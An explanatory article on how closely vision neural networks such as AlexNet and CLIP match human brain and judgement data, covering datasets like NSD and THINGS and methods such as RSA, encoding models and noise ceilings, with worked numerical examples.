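# How closely image-trained neural networks match human visual representations, and what language training changes

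## What is compared when a vision network is set beside a person?

An artificial neural network trained on photographs represents each image as a pattern of numbers, while a person looking at the same image represents it as a pattern of firing nerve cells. Representational alignment is the degree to which two such systems treat the same images as similar or different. Researchers have measured it between vision networks and people for more than a decade and found a partial match. They disagree about why networks that learn from images paired with captions often score closer to people than networks that learn from images alone. Language could be the reason, but captioned networks also tend to train on far more images, and more varied ones.

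A mug shaped like a cow can be grouped with cows by appearance or with ordinary mugs by category. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) compared how people's judgements, people's visual cortex and neural networks handle pictures of such objects. In visual cortex, the activity for animal-shaped objects resembled the activity for real animals and differed from that for other objects of the same category. The networks grouped the objects by what they are, which agreed with people's own judgements of what is animate. So there is no single human answer to compare a network with, because people's judgements and their visual cortex group the same objects differently.

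In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) measured the distances between representations of 99 photographs of animals, animal-shaped objects and ordinary objects, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two pictures. In AlexNet, an early network trained to name the category of a picture, the animal-shaped objects lay 0.77 from ordinary objects and 1.18 from animals. In CLIP, a network trained on captions, both distances were 1.02. CLIP thus placed the animal-shaped objects equally far from both groups, which still doesn't match their position in visual cortex. A caption-writing program built on CLIP described one of them, a cow mug, as a coffee cup "with a cow on it", which seems to fit this intermediate position.

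The cortical response also changes over a fraction of a second. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) used scalp electrodes and found that the animal-like response comes first, while signals that reflect the object's true identity arrive later and are weaker. An old worry about all such work is that animals and objects differ in shape and texture as well as in being alive. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) addressed this with "visual anagrams", computer-generated images whose interpretation changes radically while nearly all the lower-level features stay the same. They concluded that human vision registers animacy itself, in addition to the features that usually go with it.

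### Representations in a brain and in a network

In this literature, a representation is the pattern of activity that an image produces in a brain region or in one layer of a network. In people, researchers mostly record it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing a great many neurons, and researchers estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each image. If a region has 1,000 voxels, its representation of the cow mug is a list of 1,000 numbers. Electrodes can record single neurons, but they have to be inserted into the brain, so most such recordings of the visual system come from monkeys.

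A network's internal representations are easier to measure than a person's. An image enters as pixel values and passes through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. Anyone with a copy of the network can record every activation exactly. In ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, the last stage before the output describes an image with a list of 2,048 numbers, called an embedding.

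The lists of voxels and activations differ in length, and the twelfth voxel does not correspond to the twelfth activation. Researchers therefore either check whether the two systems find the same pairs of images similar (representational similarity analysis) or fit a regression that predicts each voxel from the embedding (an encoding model). In both cases they compare measurements. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system's internal state from what an instrument or task reveals of it. The two can coincide for a network but never for a person, and a blurred or noisy recording lowers the score of even a perfect model. Similarity judgements are another measurement of the human side, and the cow mug shows that they need not agree with brain scans.

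The location of the recording in the brain matters as much. Vision occupies about a third of the human cerebral cortex. Signals from the eyes reach early visual cortex, at the back of the head, where cells respond to simple local properties such as the tilt of an edge. *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* documents this tuning in V1, the first cortical area, using ordinary photographs. From there, one stream of processing runs forward along the underside of the brain into high-level visual cortex, much of which is called ventral occipitotemporal cortex. This region contains patches that respond selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or objects. Broader gradients run across the patches, for example from animate to inanimate things and from large things to small ones.

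Vision networks follow roughly the same order. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* that early layers pick up oriented bars and spatial frequencies, while later layers pick up properties closer to meaning. The argument about captions almost entirely concerns the later layers and the high-level brain areas, because a caption adds little information about the tilt of an edge.

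### Two meanings of "alignment"

In writing about artificial intelligence, "alignment" more often means value alignment, which is building systems whose goals and conduct fit human values. Representational alignment concerns only how a system arranges its inputs. A network could group animals and mugs exactly as people do and have no goals. The two kinds of alignment may still be linked. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) reports that agents with more human-like representations learned human value functions faster and more safely. Muttenthaler and colleagues raise the possibility that representational alignment could provide a basis for work on values, but neither claim means that a similarity score measures safety.

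Neuroscientists compare vision networks with people because a network that matches the brain is a working hypothesis about how the brain computes, and they can take the network apart and retrain it. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, make the comparison to learn which of a network's internal distinctions correspond to human concepts.

### Four kinds of model

The networks in these comparisons differ in size and in wiring, but the division that matters here is by what they learn from.

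Label-supervised networks learn from images that people have sorted into categories, usually ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph, the network outputs a probability for every class, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct one. The classes are only numbered, and the numbering doesn't indicate that a dog is more like a wolf than a teapot. If the trained network represents dogs and wolves as similar, it has learned this from the photographs.

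Self-supervised networks learn from images alone, typically by training to recognise that two altered copies came from the same original.

Language-supervised networks learn to match images with their captions. CLIP is the standard example. After training, its image encoder can process a photograph without a caption.

Text-only language models such as BERT and GPT-2 have never had an image as input. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and GPT-2 learned to predict the next word. To represent a photograph with such a model, researchers feed it a written description and take the embedding of the words. *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022) compared these embeddings with recordings from visual cortex.

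Bavaresco and colleagues compared all four kinds of model. They used self-supervised, label-supervised and caption-trained versions of two vision architectures, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer, along with five text-only models. They describe training on labels as "minimal language supervision", which is reasonable because somebody had to choose the category words. Labels and captions differ in how much language they contain, and only the self-supervised vision networks get none.

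### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They first trained a network to produce an image's caption word by word, but it learned slowly. A simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption, regardless of their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times faster. They then replaced prediction with matching, in which CLIP picks the right caption for an image from a set of candidates, and this made training another four times as efficient.

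Training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of N images with their captions. Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768.
2. Pass the images through an image encoder and the captions through a text encoder. Both start from random settings, so neither has any earlier knowledge of pictures or of English.
3. Map both outputs into one shared space with a learned linear projection and scale each resulting vector to length 1. Call the vector for image i *u*ᵢ and the vector for caption j *v*ⱼ.
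4. Compute the similarity of every image to every caption, *s*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This gives an N × N table with the true pairs on its diagonal.
5. Adjust both encoders so that the N similarities on the diagonal rise and the N² − N others fall.

The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is

$$
L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]
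$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption, given image i, and the second is the probability it assigns to the right image, given caption i. Averaging the two directions makes the loss symmetric. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of log N, about 10.4 for a batch of this size, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities CLIP assigns to captions. Suppose the right caption's cosine similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than a wrong caption's. With τ = 1, the right caption is only 1.1 times as probable as the wrong one. With τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, it is about four times as probable, and with τ = 0.01, more than 20,000 times. CLIP learns τ along with its other parameters, and Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01 because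 training otherwise became unstable. A later variant, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), replaces the competition within the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and caption match.

A caption can give details of a scene that object labels leave out. According to *Brain2Text Decoding Model Reveals the Neural Mechanisms of Visual Semantic Processing* (2025), each picture in the COCO collection of everyday photographs comes with five captions as well as labels drawn from 80 categories. One COCO caption reads "A man rides a giant wave on his surfboard." Labels would identify the person and the surfboard, and the caption adds the riding, the size of the wave and whose board it is. Another caption describes a bathroom counter with two sinks under two mirrors, which gives a count and a spatial arrangement.

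The loss does not force CLIP to use all the information in a caption. If only one caption in the batch mentions a surfboard, then "surfboard" is enough to find the match, and the encoder can ignore who is riding what. CLIP needs relations and attributes only when the batch contains similar examples that differ in nothing else. A caption offers more information than a label, but experiments are needed to show how much of it ends up in the image encoder.

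Many captions are also less descriptive than COCO's. COCO's annotators were told to describe the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, without proper names. People who post photographs online have no such instructions and rarely describe what is already visible. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found that one image-caption pair from COCO was about as useful as five from the photo-sharing site Flickr for training CLIP to recognise objects.

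Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. The resulting dataset has roughly 300 times as many images as ImageNet and was designed to cover a much wider range of subjects. Comparing the released CLIP with an ImageNet network therefore means changing the language training, the quantity of data and its variety all at once.

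### The same game without words: SimCLR and SLIP

SimCLR shows how little of this machinery depends on language. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, alter every image in the batch twice, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two altered views of one photograph form the matching pair. The other 2(N − 1) views in the batch are the wrong answers. For views i and j of the same photograph the loss is

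$$
\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}}
$$

where *z* is the embedding of a view, sim is again the cosine and the sum runs over all 2N views except i itself. This is CLIP's formula with a second picture in the caption's place.

The choice of alterations strongly affects what the network learns. With cropping alone, two patches of one photograph usually share their colours, so a network can match them by colour and learn little about objects. Distorting the colours prevents this. The choice of matching pairs determines which differences a network learns to disregard. SimCLR learns to disregard framing and tint, while CLIP learns to disregard whatever captions leave out, which is a different and much larger set. SimCLR is trained to treat photographs of two different dogs as a mismatch, but CLIP can represent them similarly if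 their captions are similar.

Because the two methods are so similar, researchers can make a matched comparison, in which the networks share their architecture and training images and differ only in the training objective. The match is never perfect. Santurkar and colleagues point out that CLIP needs a separate text encoder and has half as many wrong answers per batch as SimCLR.

SLIP trains one image encoder on both tasks. Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021), in *SLIP*, give the encoder one crop of each photograph to match with its caption and two altered views to match with each other, then add the losses:

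$$
L_{\text{SLIP}} = L_{\text{CLIP}} + c\,L_{\text{SimCLR}}
$$

"SLIP: Self-supervision meets Language-Image Pre-training" reports that adding CLIP's caption-matching loss to SimCLR's loss for matching altered views of an image works well with equal weights (c = 1). It also compares CLIP, SimCLR and SLIP versions of the same Vision Transformers, trained on the same 15 million Flickr images. With the mid-sized transformer, a simple classifier reading the frozen embeddings named ImageNet categories correctly 64.0% of the time for SimCLR, 66.5% for CLIP and 72.1% for SLIP. Captions and altered views evidently teach an encoder partly different things, but ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure whether either makes it more like a person.

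### The human side: NSD and THINGS

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of human data. The Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD) is the larger source of brain data. Allen, St-Yves and colleagues screened 14 people and kept the eight with the cleanest recordings (*A massive 7T fMRI dataset to bridge cognitive neuroscience and artificial intelligence*). In 30 to 40 scanning sessions over a year, each participant viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs from COCO, most of them three times. Each photograph appeared for three seconds, and participants reported whether they had seen it at any earlier point in the experiment. The scanner's very strong magnet (7 tesla) allowed voxels 1.8 millimetres across.

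All eight participants were supposed to see a shared set of 1,000 images, but four could not complete every session, and Bavaresco and colleagues count 906 that everyone saw at least once. The recordings are noisy even with this equipment. Allen and colleagues estimate that in a typical voxel of visual cortex, about 36% of the variation in response comes from the picture. COCO's captions make NSD convenient for testing text-only models, although the participants never read the captions.

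In *THINGS*, Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built an image set around objects. They sampled 1,854 concepts from the concrete, picturable nouns of American English and gathered 26,107 photographs, at least 12 for each concept. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) added human data in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Three people viewed 8,740 of the images, covering 720 objects, during fMRI. Four others viewed 22,448 images during magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields to track its responses from moment to moment. In the largest part, a behavioural odd-one-out task, 12,340 people made 4.70 million choices, each time picking which of three objects was least like the other two. The candelabra is the obvious choice when it appears with a cat and a dog, but Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues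 (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, give knife, table and candelabra as an example with no obvious answer. A newer set, *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, adds fMRI from four people who viewed 4,320 THINGS images.

NSD thus has busy scenes and very few viewers. THINGS covers objects far more evenly and has judgements from thousands of people but, like NSD, brain scans from only a handful. Its designers chose the objects by going through English nouns, so every object already has an English name. That is a sensible way to sample the visible world, but it may favour models that learned from English.

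## How is the similarity between a network and a person measured?

Most comparisons between vision networks and people use representational similarity analysis (RSA), odd-one-out accuracy or an encoding model. A score of 0.4 means something different for each measure, and the highest attainable score is usually well below 1 because the human data are noisy.

### Representational similarity analysis

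*Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced the method, which compares distances between patterns instead of the patterns themselves, so voxels don't have to be matched with a network's units. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) set out the procedure in three steps in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*.

1. Show the same N images to a person and to a network, and record the pattern that each image produces.
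2. Within each system, compute how different the two patterns are for every pair of images. The results fill an N × N table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The diagonal is zero and the two halves mirror each other, which leaves N(N − 1)/2 separate values.
3. Correlate the values in one matrix with the matching values in the other.

Both matrices are the same size, however many voxels or activations went into them. The 906 photographs that all eight NSD participants saw give 409,965 pairs.

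Researchers must choose a distance measure for the second step. Suppose three voxels respond to a dog with 1, 2 and 3, and to a wolf with 2, 4 and 6. The Euclidean distance between the patterns is 3.7. The correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation, is zero because the wolf produces the same pattern at twice the strength. Bavaresco and colleagues use the cosine distance, which also ignores overall strength but does not subtract each pattern's mean first.

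A person's RDM can come from behaviour as well as from a scanner. The NSD participants also arranged 100 of the photographs in a circular arena on a screen, placing similar ones close together, and the distances between the photographs give an RDM. For THINGS, Chen, Liu and colleagues measured the similarity of two objects by how often people kept them together in the odd-one-out task (*Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*).

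Four photographs can illustrate the calculation: a dog on a street, a car on a street, a wolf in snow and a van in snow. The table ranks the six possible pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6) for a person and for two imaginary networks, one that groups photographs by background and one that groups them by meaning.

| Pair | Person | Background network | Meaning network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 3 | 1 |
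| car–van | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| dog–car | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog–van | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| wolf–car | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| wolf–van | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The usual way to compare two such columns is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between the two ranks of a pair and *n* is the number of pairs, then, when no ranks are tied,

$$
\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

For the background network, the squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. For the meaning network, they add up to 4, so ρ = 0.89. A ρ of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

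Nili and colleagues prefer to compare the ranks of the distances between patterns of neural activity, because fMRI may distort the distances themselves. A network's distances could then be correct without being proportional to the measured ones, but comparing ranks requires only that the two sets be in the same order.

Spearman's coefficient, though, can score crude models too highly. A model that distinguishes only two categories would rate dog–wolf and car–van as equally alike and the other four pairs as equally unlike. Its Spearman correlation with the person is 0.83, nearly as high as the meaning network's 0.89. Kendall's τ_A is the number of pairs of matrix entries that both systems put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of such pairs. Ties add nothing to the score, so the two-category model gets only 0.53, compared with 0.73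 for the meaning network. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, where the true model was known, two category models scored higher than the true model under Spearman's coefficient, but the true model scored highest under τ_A. The difference matters less for real networks, which seldom produce exact ties.

Noise also inflates the distances. Two recordings of the same brain looking at the same image will differ slightly, so the distance between them comes out above zero. Nili and colleagues correct for this by splitting the recordings in half. They use one half to find the direction that best separates the responses to two images, then measure the separation along that direction in the other half. If the brain doesn't distinguish the two images, the result averages zero.

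To check whether an RSA score could be due to chance, researchers shuffle the image labels of one matrix, often 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Four photographs allow only 24 orderings, so even a perfect score would have a 1-in-24 chance of arising by luck. The toolbox requires at least 20 images for this test. Nili and colleagues still call the test "a very low bar" because many quite different models pass it. Testing whether one model scores reliably higher than another is more informative.

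### Odd-one-out accuracy

In the odd-one-out task, most people shown a dog, a wolf and a car would pick the car. A network doesn't pick an image itself, so researchers derive a choice from its embeddings. Muttenthaler and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs, find the most similar pair, and treat the remaining image as the network's answer. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which this answer matches the human one, which would be one third for random guessing.

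In the worked example, the meaning network rates the dog and wolf as most alike and leaves out the car, as the person does. The background network pairs the dog with the car because both are on a street, and leaves out the wolf. The four photographs form four triplets. The meaning network agrees with the person on all four and the background network on none, which is worse than guessing. Their RSA scores were 0.89 and 0.14, respectively. The meaning network misorders only some of the less similar pairs, which doesn't affect its odd-one-out accuracy because that depends only on which pair in each triplet is ranked most similar.

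People often disagree about the answer. If 15 out of 25 people leave out the candelabra, a network that always gives the same answer can match at most 60% of them. To estimate the limit for the whole task, the researchers who collected the judgements gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets. The spread of those answers implied a maximum accuracy of 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point. The usable range therefore runs from 33% to 67%, and a network at 50% is about halfway. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that VICE, a model that learns a description of each object directly from people's choices, comes close to the limit at about 64%. However, VICE does not process the images themselves, so it can handle only those with human answers in its training data.

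Muttenthaler and colleagues report accuracy in two ways. In the "zero-shot" version they use the embeddings as they are. In the second version they first fit a linear transformation W, called a linear probe, which can stretch, shrink and mix the features of the embedding. They turn the similarities into probabilities, so that the probability of leaving out the car is

$$
p(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{S_{\text{dog,wolf}}}}{e^{S_{\text{dog,wolf}}}+e^{S_{\text{dog,car}}}+e^{S_{\text{wolf,car}}}}
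$$

where S is the similarity after the transformation. If S is 2 for dog and wolf and 1 for the other two pairs, the probability is 0.58. Fitting adjusts W to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries in W. The researchers then test the probe on triplets of objects that played no part in the fitting. A network with low zero-shot accuracy and high probe accuracy contains the distinctions people use but gives them too little weight.

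### Encoding models

Bavaresco and colleagues fit their encoding models, one regression per voxel, as follows.

1. Pass the images through the network and collect the embeddings from one layer.
2. Compress the embeddings with principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with a smaller number of combinations. They keep enough combinations to preserve 99% of the variance. Call the resulting table *Z*, with one row per image.
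3. For each voxel *v*, find the weights that best turn the rows of *Z* into the voxel's measured responses *y*ᵥ.
4. Predict the voxel's responses to images left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the measurements.

The third step uses ridge regression, which chooses the weights

$$
\hat\beta_v = \arg\min_{\beta}\left\{\lVert y_v - Z\beta\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2\right\}
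$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second term penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With a single feature *z*, the fitted weight is Σ*zy*/(Σ*z*² + α), so a larger α pulls it towards zero.

The penalty is needed because there are often more features than images. Without it, the regression can reproduce the training responses exactly, including their noise, and then fail on new images. In *Monkey See, Model Knew*, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues fit 5,920 weights per voxel to 500 training images. They try values of α from 0.1 to 10 million for each voxel and score the result on another 500 images.

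Bavaresco and colleagues have fewer images, so they use five-fold cross-validation. They divide the 906 photographs into five parts, fit the regression on four of them (about 725 images) and test it on the fifth, repeating until each part has been tested once. Within each training set, they choose α from 20 candidates by leaving out one image at a time. The final score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over the five tests.

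When a model's predictions are correctly scaled, the share of variation they explain in a voxel's response is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16%. The score for a brain region is an average over voxels, so it depends on which voxels are included. Bavaresco and colleagues average only the voxels that the model predicts significantly better than chance. Conwell and colleagues select voxels before fitting any model, keeping those with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.2. Raw scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

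Researchers must also choose which layer of the network to use, for both RSA and encoding. Bavaresco and colleagues tried every layer and reported the best, chosen separately for each voxel in encoding and for each participant in RSA. Picking the best of many layers inflates the score slightly by chance, and more so in a deeper network, unless the layer is chosen using separate data. Chen and colleagues fixed one layer in advance for their three networks, which share the ResNet-50 architecture and so have corresponding layers. They chose the final pooling layer because the networks' RDMs differed most there. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the embedding at or near the end of each network, having found that earlier layers match the odd-one-out judgements less well.

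### Noise ceilings

A noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could reach, given the noise in the human data. The 67% limit on odd-one-out accuracy is one example. For an encoding model, the ceiling is estimated from repeated viewings of the same photograph, because the picture cannot cause differences between a voxel's responses to it. In a typical NSD voxel, the picture accounts for about 36% of the variation, so a model that predicted the true response to every picture would correlate with the measurements at √0.36 = 0.6. A network that scores 0.3 has reached half of the attainable correlation, or a quarter of the attainable variance (0.09 out of 0.36). Both measures appear in the literature, and the share of correlation makes the same result look considerably better.

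For RSA, researchers usually estimate the ceiling from differences between people. Nobody knows the true dissimilarity matrix, so Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling.

- For the upper bound, average all participants' matrices and correlate each participant's matrix with that average. The average includes the participant's own data, noise and all, so the result is too high.
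- For the lower bound, correlate each participant's matrix with the average of the other participants. The result is too low, because an average over a limited number of people is itself noisy.

Suppose three people rank the six pairs of the worked example as 1-2-3-4-5-6, 1-3-2-4-6-5 and 2-1-3-5-4-6. Averaging their rankings gives the order in the table. The three rankings correlate with that order at 1.00, 0.89 and 0.89, and the average of these correlations, 0.92, is the upper bound. Each person's ranking correlates with the average of the other two at 1.00, 0.79 and 0.79, which gives a lower bound of 0.86. The meaning network correlates with the three people at 0.89, 0.83 and 0.66, an average of 0.79. This is below the lower bound, so the network lacks some of the structure these people share.

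A network that reaches the ceiling may still be wrong. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the data cannot reject it, but more data might reveal its shortcomings. A low ceiling is easy to reach. Nili and colleagues advise looking for a better model when the best one is below the ceiling, and improving the experiment when the best one reaches a ceiling far below 1.

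A ceiling computed across people also counts real individual differences as noise. If one participant is a birdwatcher and represents birds in unusual detail, the ceiling drops even though the recording was fine. *Natural scenes reveal diverse representations of 2D and 3D body pose* avoided this by estimating a separate ceiling within each of the eight NSD participants.

Many papers divide scores by the ceiling, so that a score of 1 is the best the data allow. Bavaresco and colleagues do this in their RSA plots but not for their encoding scores, arguing that the division can confuse the quality of the data with the size of the effect. This objection is fair because, for a voxel with a ceiling of 0.1, a small error in the score or the ceiling changes the ratio a great deal.

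### Separating two networks' contributions

CLIP and a network trained on labels may both match visual cortex because both distinguish animals from vehicles. To find out whether CLIP adds anything, researchers have to remove what the two have in common. In RSA they use a partial correlation. If *a* is the network of interest, *b* the brain and *c* the control network, the correlation between *a* and *b* with *c* held constant is

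$$
\rho_{ab\cdot c}=\frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{ac}\,\rho_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{ac}^2)(1-\rho_{bc}^2)}}
$$

The numerator subtracts the similarity that *a* and *b* would show merely because both resemble *c*. In the worked example, the background network has a correlation of 0.14 with both the person and the meaning network. Holding the meaning network constant reduces the background network's correlation with the person to 0.04. When the background network is held constant instead, the meaning network's correlation with the person falls only from 0.89 to 0.88.

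Real networks overlap much more. The RDMs of the three networks Chen and colleagues compared had pairwise correlations of 0.43 to 0.63. Suppose CLIP correlates with a brain region at 0.20, the control network correlates with that region at 0.15, and the two networks correlate with each other at 0.5. CLIP's partial correlation with the region is then 0.15.

Chen and colleagues define two effects in this way. The sentence description effect is the correlation between CLIP and the brain, controlling for both a label-supervised ResNet-50 and MoCo, a self-supervised network. The verbal categorisation effect is the correlation between the label-supervised network and the brain, controlling for MoCo alone. These names are interpretations, because the formula only removes what the control networks represent. The correlation that remains for CLIP could come from captions or from any other difference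 between CLIP and the controls, including its larger training set.

For encoding models the corresponding method is variance partitioning. Researchers fit one regression with the vision network's features, one with the language model's features and one with both, and record the share of variance that each explains on held-out images. Suppose vision alone explains 0.30, language alone 0.26 and both together 0.33. Then:

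- vision's unique share is 0.33 − 0.26 = 0.07
- language's unique share is 0.33 − 0.30 = 0.03
- the shared part is 0.30 + 0.26 − 0.33 = 0.23

The three parts add up to 0.33. About 70% of the explained variance is shared by both models, and the calculation cannot assign it to either. This shared variance may reflect visual features that captions happen to describe, or meanings that the vision network has picked up from images. Either 0.26 or 0.03 can be cited as the contribution of language, depending on whether the shared variance is included.

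With three predictors the same logic requires seven regressions. Conwell and colleagues predict human brain responses from a vision network, a language model and the responses of macaque monkeys to the same photographs. They fit each predictor alone, each pair, and all three together. The language model's unique share is the score of the full regression minus the score of the regression with only the vision network and the monkeys. The part common to all three is

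$$
R^2_{M}+R^2_{V}+R^2_{L}-R^2_{MV}-R^2_{ML}-R^2_{VL}+R^2_{MVL}
$$

where the letters stand for monkeys, vision and language. Since every term is an estimate, errors accumulate, and a small part can even come out negative.

### Why RSA and encoding models can rank networks differently

An encoding model gives each feature its own weight for each voxel, while classic RSA gives every feature the same weight. This difference can have a large effect. Suppose the background network in the four-photograph example has just two features. One is +10 on a street and −10 in snow, and the other is +1 for an animal and −1 for a vehicle. With equal weights, the background feature dominates the distances, so dog and car are 2 apart while dog and wolf are 20 apart. The Spearman correlation with the person's ranking is exactly 0, slightly lower than the 0.14 above because some pairs are now tied.

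Suppose a voxel responds to animals but not to vehicles. Given enough training images, a regression puts all its weight on the animal feature and none on the background, and predicts the voxel almost perfectly. The network therefore passes this test even though it fails the other. The ridge penalty limits this somewhat, because it discourages the large weight that a feature with small values needs, but the regression can still use the features in different proportions from the network.

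*Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) shows that both methods ultimately evaluate the same statistic of the activity patterns, the one that determines the distances between them. In practice, the methods differ in how freely the researcher lets the feature weights vary, and some methods fall in between. *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis* (Kaniuth and Hebart, 2022) keeps the dissimilarity matrices but fits weights to the features before comparing the matrices. In the example, multiplying the animal feature by 20 raises the Spearman correlation from 0 to 0.72. The linear probe of Muttenthaler and colleagues does much the same for odd-one-out judgements. Another hybrid, voxel-encoding RSA, first predicts every voxel with a regression and then builds the network's matrix from the predicted responses.

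The choice of method sometimes changes the result. *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation* compares self-supervised and label-supervised networks using both voxel-encoding RSA and classic RSA. Classic RSA gave lower scores throughout, but the self-supervised networks generally did as well as the label-supervised ones under both methods. The one exception was in the front part of high-level visual cortex, where the label-supervised network scored higher on an image set that varied object orientation, but only under classic RSA. Bavaresco and colleagues found a similar discrepancy between layers of a single language model, KaLM Embedding, whose encoding scores peaked at layers 31 to 35, while its RSA match with place-selective cortex peaked at layer 46.

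An encoding model shows, voxel by voxel, where in a region the network predicts well. RSA needs no training images and can equally easily compare a network with a brain scan, a network with a person's judgements, or a person with a monkey. For the argument about captions, the main difference is that classic RSA is the harder test. A high RSA score means that the network already gives the same distinctions the same prominence as the brain does, whereas a high encoding score means only that the information is somewhere in the network and a weighted sum can extract it. The flexibility of regression may even hide real differences between networks. Conwell, Prince and colleagues, in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, found that many networks predict the brain about equally well although their representations clearly differ, and they suspect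 that the standard methods are too flexible.

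## How closely do networks trained only on images match human vision?

Networks trained only on images already match human vision fairly well, and any gain from captions has to be measured against that baseline. Their early layers resemble early visual areas and their late layers resemble high-level ones, even without training on category labels. But the match is incomplete, and it has improved little in ten years, although networks have become larger and more accurate.

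### Which layers match which areas

The evidence for an orderly match between network layers and brain areas dates from *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). The researchers recorded from two macaques as the animals viewed pictures of objects from eight categories, in varied poses on unrelated backgrounds. They recorded in inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest area of the monkey's object-recognition pathway, and in V4, which supplies most of IT's input. They then generated thousands of small networks and used regression to predict responses at 168 IT recording sites from each network. Networks that sorted the objects into categories better also predicted the neural responses better. Among networks tuned for sorting, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.78.

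They then built a four-layer network that categorized objects about as well as people do. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable (non-noise) variance in IT responses, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. The layer below predicted 51.7% in V4, more than the top layer predicted there. They used neural data only to fit the final regression weights. A hypothetical model given every object's correct category predicted IT responses significantly less well than the network did, so IT must represent more than category.

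Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, made the comparison in people, using RSA to test 37 model representations against fMRI responses to 96 pictures. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's labels, matched them best. The table gives Kendall's τ_A between each of AlexNet's eight layers and two regions of the human brain.

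| AlexNet layer | Early visual cortex | Human IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 7 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 8 (category scores) | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.13–0.40 | 0.26–0.48 |

Early visual cortex matches layers 2 and 3 best, and IT matches layer 7 best. The match with IT drops at layer 8, in agreement with the monkey result. The network's 1,000 category scores resemble IT much less than the features used to compute them. Layer 7 still falls just short of the ceiling. Reweighting the layers and adding features that separate animals from objects, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies raised the correlation to 0.38, within the ceiling. AlexNet apparently made most of the right distinctions but weighted them wrongly.

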